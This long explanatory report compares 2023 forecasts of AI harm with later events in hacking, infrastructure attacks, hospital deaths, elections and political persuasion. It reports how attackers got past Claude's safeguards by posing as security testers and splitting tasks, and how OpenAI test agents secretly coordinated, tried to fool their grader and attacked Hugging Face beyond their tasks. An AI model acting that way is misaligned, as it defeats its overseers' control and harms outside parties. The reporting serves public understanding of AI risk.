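The team took its three domains from the 2018 malicious-use report and did not rank them. Disinformation came up more often than any other risk, although some interviewees doubted that AI would change it much. One government interviewee said that states running disinformation campaigns already have plenty of false stories, and that generative AI doesn't solve their main problem, which is reaching the right people. Interviewees agreed much more clearly that AI would help fraudsters by removing the trade-off between quality and quantity that the 2018 report had described.

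Janjeva and colleagues discussed weapon instruction and radicalisation under physical security. A chatbot can collect information that is public but hard to find. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and ways to obtain them.

The team nevertheless doubted that chatbots would help beginners much. Beginners may not know what to ask, can't easily tell whether an answer is right, and would still have to do highly skilled laboratory work. Phishing is different because the message is most of the attack. The UK Government's point about supply chains is similar, except that the obstacle there is getting materials rather than having the skill. The team's argument applies less to people who already have laboratory training. It would also weaken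 if laboratories let AI models operate their equipment directly, a possibility that worried one government interviewee.

The main example of radicalisation was Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow and said he wanted to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the Replika app, and it had encouraged him. In October 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years. The messages are good evidence that a chatbot can encourage a would-be attacker, but we can't tell from them whether he would have stayed at home without it.

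Interviewees thought chatbots would not replace human recruiters soon, because radicalisation usually starts with a trusted contact and depends on empathy and humour. They expected extremists to find AI more useful for making propaganda for people who already agreed with them. The known examples were fairly minor, such as posters from pro-al-Qaeda outlets. One workshop participant thought jihadists would be reluctant to use a chatbot to speak for them because they care about authenticity, while right-wing extremists might care less about who wrote the message.

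The two British papers mean different things by "physical". The UK Government's physical domain mostly covers AI in infrastructure, which Janjeva and colleagues treat separately as a problem of careless adoption. Radicalisation fits neither meaning well, because a conversation causes physical injury only if someone acts on it.

### Why careless adoption seemed neglected

Many of the Turing Institute's interviewees thought accidents and unintended consequences were a bigger threat than hostile states, gangs or lone attackers. One with experience as a developer expected the most catastrophic long-term risks to come from accidents.

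Janjeva and colleagues traced the neglect of unintentional harm to the habits of security agencies. When only a few people could get the most advanced technology, it made sense to look for the ones who wanted to cause harm. Now that almost anyone can use a powerful chatbot, well-meaning people, who far outnumber malicious ones, can cause harm too.

Interviewees' worries included infrastructure. They considered generative AI too unreliable for systems such as power stations, whose operators are cautious and have many layers of safeguards, but managers might adopt it too early for fear of falling behind. A supplier's employee might also use a chatbot to help write a design document, and an error in the document could reach the power station without anyone knowing where it came from.

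Amazon sold mushroom foraging guides that ChatGPT probably wrote, and some of them confused safe species with deadly ones. This is one of the clearest ways a generative AI mistake could kill someone, though the team cited no poisonings.

They also cited the Post Office scandal, in which more than 700 British postmasters faced prosecution over 14 years, mainly on evidence from faulty accounting software. Some went bankrupt or were imprisoned, and at least one suicide was linked to the scandal. The software was not AI. The case is good evidence that institutions can trust a computer for far too long, but it doesn't help estimate how often generative AI will cause comparable damage.

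The complaint about neglect is fair when applied to the earlier rankings, because the 2018 report left out accidents and the UCL workshop ranked only crimes. It is less fair when applied to the UK Government, which listed insecure use among its six most significant risks and warned that a mistake by one large organisation could cause cascading failures.

### What worried AI researchers

Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. In October 2023, their emails offering $50 for taking part reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Of these, 1,345 rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years.

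The next table shows the five scenarios that most respondents thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The last column is not part of the survey.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern | Main kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | Political |
| AI manipulates large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% | Political |
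| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | Physical |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | Political |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | Economic |

Political harms take three of the five places. Hacking and fraud, which the UK Government put first, are absent, although some respondents may have been thinking of scams when they read "deepfakes".

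With this many respondents, chance could move each percentage by about two points either way. False information leads by too much for chance to explain, but the bottom three are too close to rank reliably.

Grace and colleagues warned that the answers don't show whether respondents found a scenario concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The percentages also reflect how many people were concerned much more than how strongly they felt. If 86% of respondents had substantial concern about deepfakes and 73% had extreme concern about engineered viruses, deepfakes would still rank first.

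In the same survey, 655 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the average was 14.4%. If even the 5% figure is accurate, a ranking by expected harm would put this outcome far above deepfakes.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the figure. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Participants gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers have more mathematical training, which may make their answers somewhat less sensitive to such effects, but they have no special record as forecasters. Their expertise in training models also doesn't mean they know how hard it is to grow a virus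 or swing an election.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might be biased towards alarm. The survey team had tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, so people already preoccupied with AI's dangers are unlikely to have dominated the sample. Some bias could remain, since researchers in industry were less likely to respond than those in universities. But a general bias towards alarm would raise all the percentages and might not change their order.

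### Shared evidence or a short horizon

All three assessments treat false information as a leading danger, and none puts physical attacks first. They disagree about much of the rest. The UK Government ranks digital harm first, but it is missing from the researchers' top five. Many of the Turing Institute's interviewees worried more about accidents than about attackers.

The two British papers probably share a good deal of evidence. They use the same three domains, they appeared within two months of each other, and the Turing Institute's interviewees included government employees. The UK Government wrote that AI tools had "already been shown capable of persuading humans on political issues", and Janjeva and colleagues cite a Stanford study with almost the same words in its title, so both teams may well have relied on that study. Outsiders cannot measure the overlap because the officials named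 no sources, but it would be a mistake to treat the two papers as independent assessments.

The survey is more independent because it drew on thousands of researchers around the world. Still, most of them had seen the same year of news about ChatGPT and deepfakes, and the question included deepfakes as an example.

The 18-month horizon partly explains the UK Government's ranking. Fraudsters can use a new chatbot the day it comes out, but 18 months is little time to acquire a laboratory and learn to use it. Supply chains also offer much better protection over 18 months than over thirty years. The Turing Institute's experts set no fixed end date but often limited their judgements to the current generation of AI.

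The AI researchers put false information first when looking 30 years ahead, and the UCL delegates, looking 15 years ahead, also chose faked audio and video. The time horizon therefore can't explain why false information ranks so high. The longer horizon may well have helped engineered viruses reach joint third place in the survey.

The British papers probably agree partly because they share sources, and they probably rank sophisticated attacks low partly because they cover only the near future. The wider agreement on false information may come from real insight or from familiarity, since most people had already seen a deepfake and almost nobody had seen an AI-assisted biological attack. It would be a better test to ask the same people to rank the same harms over two years and again over thirty.

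### Forecasts that events can check

The forecasts in the UK Government's paper are unusually easy to check because they have deadlines and, in many places, probabilities. The table lists the main testable ones.

| Forecast | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Supply chains still impede the use of AI for sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
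| Criminals use AI to make scams, ransomware and voice cloning more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Physical risks rise as AI enters infrastructure | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI speeds up progress in fields such as biotechnology | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Open-source models become more capable than the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
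| Criminals succeed in creating novel malware with AI | "Less likely" | None given |
| Political risks become as significant as digital ones | "Will" | None given |
| Synthetic media make up a large share of online content by 2026 | "Could" | None given |

The sections below on cyberattacks, elections and weapons compare forecasts like these with what happened. Some are hard to judge even with hindsight, and no outcome would disprove a claim that something "could" happen. "By 2025" might mean before the year began or before it ended, and the paper's "next 18 months" ended in about April 2025. An attack in autumn 2025 would therefore count only if "by 2025" meant by the end of the year. It is also unclear whether "fully automate" covers an attack in which a person picks the target and the AI does the rest.

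A single result can't show whether a probability was sensible. If AI had fully automated hacking by the deadline, a 30% forecast would look poor but not absurd, since about three in ten events given that probability should happen. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast then gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, compared with 0.25 in both cases for a 50% forecast. The average penalty over many forecasts is much more informative than the penalty for any one of them.

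Janjeva and colleagues made looser predictions. They expected that chatbots would not soon match the human side of radicalisation and would be of limited use to unskilled people seeking biological or chemical weapons. They thought criminals might soon use AI agents to automate fraud. They also quoted the National Cyber Security Centre's forecast that deepfake campaigns were likely to become more advanced before the UK's next nationwide vote.

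The AI researchers' forecasts look further ahead and cover what a leading laboratory could build, whether or not it chose to. Grace and colleagues combined the researchers' answers and found at least an even chance that by 2033 AI could find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software without human help. The same skill at finding flaws would help an attacker. The researchers expected some physical tasks to become possible later. They gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, but the odds that a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house did not reach even until about 2040.

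## Cyberattacks and their physical effects since 2023

In 2023, the UK Government judged that digital harm was the most likely kind of harm from AI and would have the highest impact. The judgement about likelihood has held up well for hacking, since by autumn 2026 criminals and spies had AI agents that could do most of the work of breaking into a network. The judgement about impact is harder to check, partly because some of the worst effects of cyberattacks are physical. Patients have died after attacks on hospitals and laboratories, though AI played no known part in those attacks. There seems to be no documented case of an AI-run cyberattack that injured someone or wrecked machinery.

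### From assistant to intruder

In 2024, AI mostly helped hackers with small tasks. Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI's cyber division said attackers used it to write simple scripts, find coding errors and improve phishing messages, according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’* (2024). She thought it could bring a beginner up to an intermediate level, but a person still ran the attack.

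In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected a spying campaign in which Claude carried out most of the operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

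Human operators picked the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators mainly approved the big steps, such as starting the break-in or choosing which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators said they worked for security firms testing defences, and divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

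Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, measured by effort. The human operators still made most of the important decisions. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws and meant each one to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to a flaw in the test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and had started looking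 for ways to fool the program that graded them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, and they did so even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

Much of their effort was unnecessary. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours, but they believed the grader would check how they got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

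METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their numbers are therefore approximate, but the main finding is the same whether 650 or 750 agents took part. In Google DeepMind's terms, the spying campaign was misuse, while the Hugging Face attack was closer to misalignment because no user wanted it. A ranking that covers only misuse would therefore leave out the Hugging Face attack.

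AI models are also rapidly getting better at hacking in controlled tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two OpenAI models, took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, but said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

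### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the tools behind the rise, which the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks. These connect a language model to ordinary hacking software so that the model can plan an attack, try it and adjust after failed attempts. Security professionals originally used such frameworks to test their own defences.

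The best known is Artex. *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı* (Habertürk, 2026) reports the FBI's finding that an attacker using Artex could go from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. The article also cites an attack on a South Korean financial institution that reportedly exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows that an attacker may need little expertise. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

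Some criminal hackers now have more victims than they can handle. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that when one American company tried to pay a ransom, the hackers replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity.

The NCSC gave no figure for the rise. It stressed that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability. Instead, the frameworks make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy for defenders to detect. This may exaggerate the trend, because victims are more likely to notice and report a noisy attack than a quiet one.

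Annual totals don't show how large the rise was, because the latest year counted ended just before it began. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The figure of 80 is also hard to reconcile with The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), since four a week would make about 200 a year. The two figures may cover different periods or use different definitions.

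Counts of software vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use, also require careful interpretation. AI makes these flaws easier to find, but attackers exploit only a small share of those recorded.

The number of exploited flaws can grow even if attackers exploit only a small share of those recorded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploit 1% of recorded flaws and that AI doubles the number recorded from 10,000 to 20,000. If the share stays the same, the number exploited also doubles, from 100 to 200. That number wouldn't measure damage, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

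### Whether the hacking forecast held

British officials had given a 25 to 35% chance that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. On a strict reading, this had not happened even by the end of that year, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps in the campaign that Anthropic uncovered. The forecast was reasonable, but the Hugging Face attack came only about seven months after the year ended.

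The officials were almost certain that less skilled attackers would carry out attacks that had been too difficult for them. Kaiser's remark about beginners supports this, as does the Argentine case, although that case became public well after the deadline. How many attackers improved is less clear, and skill may be becoming the wrong thing to measure. Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised AI agents to work together rather than by technical skill.

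Digital harm therefore deserved its high ranking for likelihood. The officials' claim about impact can't be tested in the same way because they never gave a scale for it. The same intrusion could lead to both a stolen database and a patient's death, and measuring impact requires deciding how to weigh them against each other.

### How a digital attack becomes a physical one

A factory or power station usually has both office computers, which handle email, payroll and billing, and industrial control systems, which open valves, switch circuits and set temperatures. An attacker who wants to damage equipment normally has to get through several stages, and most attacks stop partway.

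| Stage | Why attacks often stop there | Likely help from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the office network | Staff notice the intrusion, or the software has no open flaw | Large, and well documented |
| Reaching the industrial controls | The networks are separate or have few connections | Moderate |
| Changing the physical process | The attacker must understand that particular plant | Uncertain |
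| Getting past safety systems and staff | Separate equipment shuts the process down, or workers take over by hand | Probably small |

The last column is a judgement based on the cases above, all of which concern ordinary computer networks.

Many attackers stop at the first stage because office computers already hold what they want, whether that is data for spies to steal or files for criminals to lock for ransom. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change attackers' fundamental goals, so those who wanted money before will probably still want it. The focus on data and money is an important limit on physical harm, although it doesn't apply to states at war or to terrorists.

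The separation between networks is often weaker than it should be. ITPro reports that the NCSC's annual review describes old systems in the energy sector that were not designed to go online. Companies later connected some of them, for example so that engineers could work remotely. Such equipment may be hard to update, and its flaws can go unfixed for years.

Cyberattacks have occasionally damaged industrial equipment. In 2014 Germany's information security agency reported that hackers had moved from a steel mill's office network into its production systems. Workers could not shut down a blast furnace properly, and it suffered massive damage. A few years earlier, the Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant by changing how fast they spun.

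Safety systems and manual backup limited the harm in other cases. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers went to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. In 2017 attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intrusion. Nobody was hurt, but it was a narrow escape because the system is there to prevent explosions and releases of toxic gas.

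These attacks took place before AI agents existed, and skilled teams needed months or longer to prepare them. AI could shorten the preparation, but help with the first stage alone changes little for any one target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of entering the office network, then a 20% chance of reaching the controls, a 20% chance of changing the process and a 10% chance of getting past the safety systems and staff. The chance of serious damage is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.2%. An agent that always got into the office network would raise it only to 0.4%.

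The number of attempts could matter more. If each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, ten attempts would produce an average of 0.04 successes, while 1,000 would produce four. Cheap AI agents make 1,000 attempts much more practical, at least for an attacker determined to cause damage. This calculation probably overstates the danger, since plants would strengthen their defences after the first success.

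Attackers can also cause physical effects without attacking the machinery itself. In May 2021 criminals put ransomware on the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and filling stations ran dry. Hospitals are more vulnerable to this kind of disruption because doctors can't treat patients safely without test results and records.

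### Deaths after cyberattacks

The best-documented individual death followed the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, the London laboratory company. The Health Service Journal, cited by the BBC, counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, of which 170 affected patients' care. One of those caused severe harm, 14 moderate harm and the rest low harm.

The damage spread beyond the hospitals that used Synnovis. Laboratories could not match blood normally, so doctors used types that are safe for almost anyone, and stocks of those types fell across England. Several hospitals came close to limiting transfusions to the most critical patients, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS* (2025). An attack on Wirral University Teaching Hospital in the same year as the Synnovis attack delayed cancer treatments.

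The link between cyberattacks and other deaths is less certain. In September 2020 ransomware forced a hospital in Düsseldorf to turn away ambulances, and a woman who needed urgent care died after a longer journey to another city. German prosecutors investigated whether the hackers were responsible for her death but could not establish that the delay had caused it. In Alabama, a mother sued a hospital over the death of her baby, who was born during a ransomware attack in 2019. She alleged that staff had missed signs of distress because the attack had disabled monitoring screens. The hospital denied wrongdoing.

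Individual cases are hard to judge because many of the patients were already very ill. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), the American study behind the 34 to 38% rise in hospital deaths mentioned in the first section, avoids this problem by comparing large groups of patients. In an earlier version, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They studied patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because hospitals under attack often send new emergencies elsewhere, which changes the mix of patients. They used hospitals that were not under attack to estimate how many of these patients would have died anyway.

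The earlier version found that deaths in hospital rose by 21% or 36%, depending on the comparison group. The 21% result was only marginally significant, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time if attacks had no effect. In the most disruptive attacks, the rise was between 36% and 55%, as one would expect if the disruption was killing people.

However, McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the patients who died during the attacks may have had only weeks to live, or the many deaths from other causes over the longer period may hide a real effect.

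The estimated number of deaths has also changed. In 2024 it was 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years (SecureWorld, 2024), and it later rose to between 69 and 76. Both estimates exclude patients who were not on Medicare.

AI probably had nothing to do with these deaths. The American data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the accounts of the London attack don't mention AI. But if AI doubled the number of hospital attacks and the additional attacks were as harmful as the earlier ones, the later estimate implies roughly 70 more deaths among Medicare patients over six years. The attack on the Argentine healthcare organisation shows that AI agents can already get into this kind of network, although Loui described no harm to patients there.

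### The FBI's warning about critical infrastructure

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI in campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. AI tools carried out several stages of the intrusions with limited human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. Recent victims included an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants and background checks. Officials increasingly suspect that the attackers were hackers linked to China who used Artex. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China rejects the accusation.

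The warning concerns intrusion and stolen data, not damage to equipment or injuries. In the US, "critical infrastructure" includes banks, hospitals and food producers as well as power stations. Hackers who read a water company's email have attacked critical infrastructure, even if they never reach the systems that control the water. Still, spies who steal plans and passwords could later use them for sabotage.

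In late November, a cyberattack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. Regular payments continued, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). If they had stopped for long, some people would have struggled to buy food or heat their homes, which could have affected their health.

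techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* summarises the NCSC's forecast as saying that AI-powered malware will "likely" feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, while IBTimes UK gives the wording as "highly likely". The forecast would come true even if the attack caused no physical damage, for example if AI-written ransomware locked a power company's billing system without interrupting the electricity supply.

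On the day of the FBI's warning, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence agency MI6, went further and included attacks on critical infrastructure among the "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, CBS News reported in *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The lack of physical damage so far does not rule out this risk.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

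AI that can find a software flaw for a criminal can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. Anthropic gives this as its reason for continuing to develop models that can hack, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the spying campaign. The British government's Project DROMOS, which uses AI to search government code, found hundreds of potential problems in its pilot, according to techUK. Defenders also have an advantage because they can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, and once they remove a flaw, no attacker can use it.

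Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the dry brush. On this view, AI will expose decades of neglected weaknesses, and the organisations that fix them will be safer. There is some support for this argument in the NCSC's finding that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

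The main objection is that finding flaws is much faster than fixing them. Martin reports the NCSC's warning that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Haigh therefore advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Many are much slower than that, since the autumn attacks exploited known weaknesses that their owners should have fixed earlier.

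Fixing security flaws is slow partly because defenders have to keep their systems running. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a server, but a hospital whose own agent did so could lose its patient records in the middle of the day. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, David Chismon of the NCSC calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks will grow while automated defence may struggle to keep up. The outages of autumn 2026, which affected banks, Microsoft services and American air traffic control, suggest that he is right to worry. TechRadar reports that they seem to have happened because companies and agencies rushed out updates to stay ahead of AI-assisted attackers. In a hospital or a control tower, a rushed update can itself put people in danger.

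In 2024 American officials still thought that AI gave defenders a clear advantage. By late 2026 Chismon expected attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term. Attackers could keep that advantage longest in industry, where some equipment can't be updated. Haigh advises taking old systems offline if nobody can scan, update or monitor them properly. This removes one of the easiest routes from a hacked network to a physical accident, but engineers who used the connection will have to go back to visiting the site.

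## Elections, persuasion and power since 2023

In 2023 the UK Government forecast that AI's risks to politics would become as significant as its digital risks by 2025. AI had spread through politics by then, but nobody has shown that it decided a national election.

AI can do political harm in at least three ways. People can use it to make deceptive content, such as a fake video of a candidate, or to change voters' minds in conversation. It can also concentrate power among the people who control it. Researchers can count fakes and test persuasion in experiments, but the concentration of power is still mostly a forecast.

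### Deceptive content in the 2024 elections

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, searched media reports for election-related uses of generative AI in all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) counts 215 incidents, with at least one in 80% of the countries. Candidates and parties were responsible for a quarter of the incidents, foreign actors were responsible for a fifth, and nearly half had no known source.

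The reports described 69% of the incidents as harmful. This figure shows how people wrote about the incidents, and journalists have more reason to write about a malicious fake than about a translated speech. IPIE acknowledges that the effect on any particular election is still hard to measure.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them (*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Knight First Amendment Institute). In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters so that the government couldn't punish them for critical coverage. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to speak to voters.

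The other 39 were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that none would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Before the New Hampshire primary, a recorded phone call used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message. Simple edits, such as slowing down a speech to make the speaker sound drunk, were also much more common than AI fakes, appearing seven times as often in one American collection of election misinformation.

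The cost comparison works well for one recording that goes to everybody, but less well for thousands of different messages, because each would need its own actor or editor.

The Alan Turing Institute told the UK Parliament that AI fakes had little effect on the 2024 election results because there were few of them compared with false statements from politicians and influencers, and because the people who watched them often agreed with them already. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the institute found far more viral AI disinformation in the US presidential race than in earlier elections, though still a moderate amount. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that the institute found no conclusive evidence that AI had changed the outcome of the US race.

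In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, had unexpectedly won after a huge TikTok campaign. The court's reasons included the opaque use of digital technology and AI. But coordinated accounts and undeclared money seem to have mattered more than AI, and the public evidence doesn't show how many votes the campaign changed.

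### AI adverts in the 2026 US midterms

American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

The estimate comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. Its staff look for AI labels, news reports and visible signs of AI, according to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They miss adverts in which the AI is well hidden, so the true total is probably higher. The 2024 figure was under $50,000, so missing even a few adverts that year would greatly exaggerate the ratio, though the increase is still very large.

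Money is one reason campaigns now use AI to make polished adverts. Fred Davis, who makes campaign adverts, said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). AI therefore saves much more on a polished advert than on the crude fakes of 2024.

Many of the adverts were too absurd to fool anyone, such as one that showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed hiding in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians. Others were closer to forgery. An advert against El-Sayed included a fabricated family photograph, and one in Texas showed the Democratic candidate James Talarico saying things he had never said. Only 27% of the 220 adverts the project had found by 11 October carried an AI label.

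The adverts' effect on votes is unclear. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, but they might have lost by more without the adverts. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes strategists from both parties who found the adverts unmemorable or less effective than traditional ones, but these are opinions. Changing votes may not be the adverts' main use. According to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026), researchers at New York University thought such adverts would probably work better for raising money and getting supporters to vote.

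### Foreign influence campaigns

Governments also use AI to influence politics abroad. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign. It titled its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* because both campaigns hid behind people or organisations that seemed independent.

Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published work was original research by these employees. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

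The Russians' greatest success needed little AI. They said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Polish news report about one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), AI-made fakes were a minority of the Russians' work, and the group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses.

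The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI rated the campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the place where it started. The Russian operation scored 5, the Iranian articles 4 and the Iranian comments 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. A politician who denounces a false story raises its score by helping to spread it.

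A government interviewee told the Turing Institute in 2023 that the hard part is reaching readers, and Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point. The contrast between the articles and the comments fits this. The Iranians reached readers by publishing in an outlet that already had an audience. Fluent English probably helped, since editors are more likely to accept an article that reads well. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier.

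OpenAI's account has two weaknesses as evidence. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* notes that the operators exaggerated, and even asked ChatGPT to help find events they could take credit for. OpenAI can also see only what happens on its own systems, so it would not detect a more careful group, which would run a freely available model on its own computers.

### How well chatbots persuade

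Unlike a fake video, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much this matters in three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and compared these participants with people whom no model had tried to persuade.

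A typical chat lasted about nine minutes. The most persuasive setup moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, roughly 40% of the effect remained.

Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, which would raise an effect of 8 points to about 12. Better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less, which counts against a common fear, reflected in the UK Government's 2023 warning about "hyper-targeted content". Using a larger model also mattered less, so a group without the largest models could still build a persuasive one.

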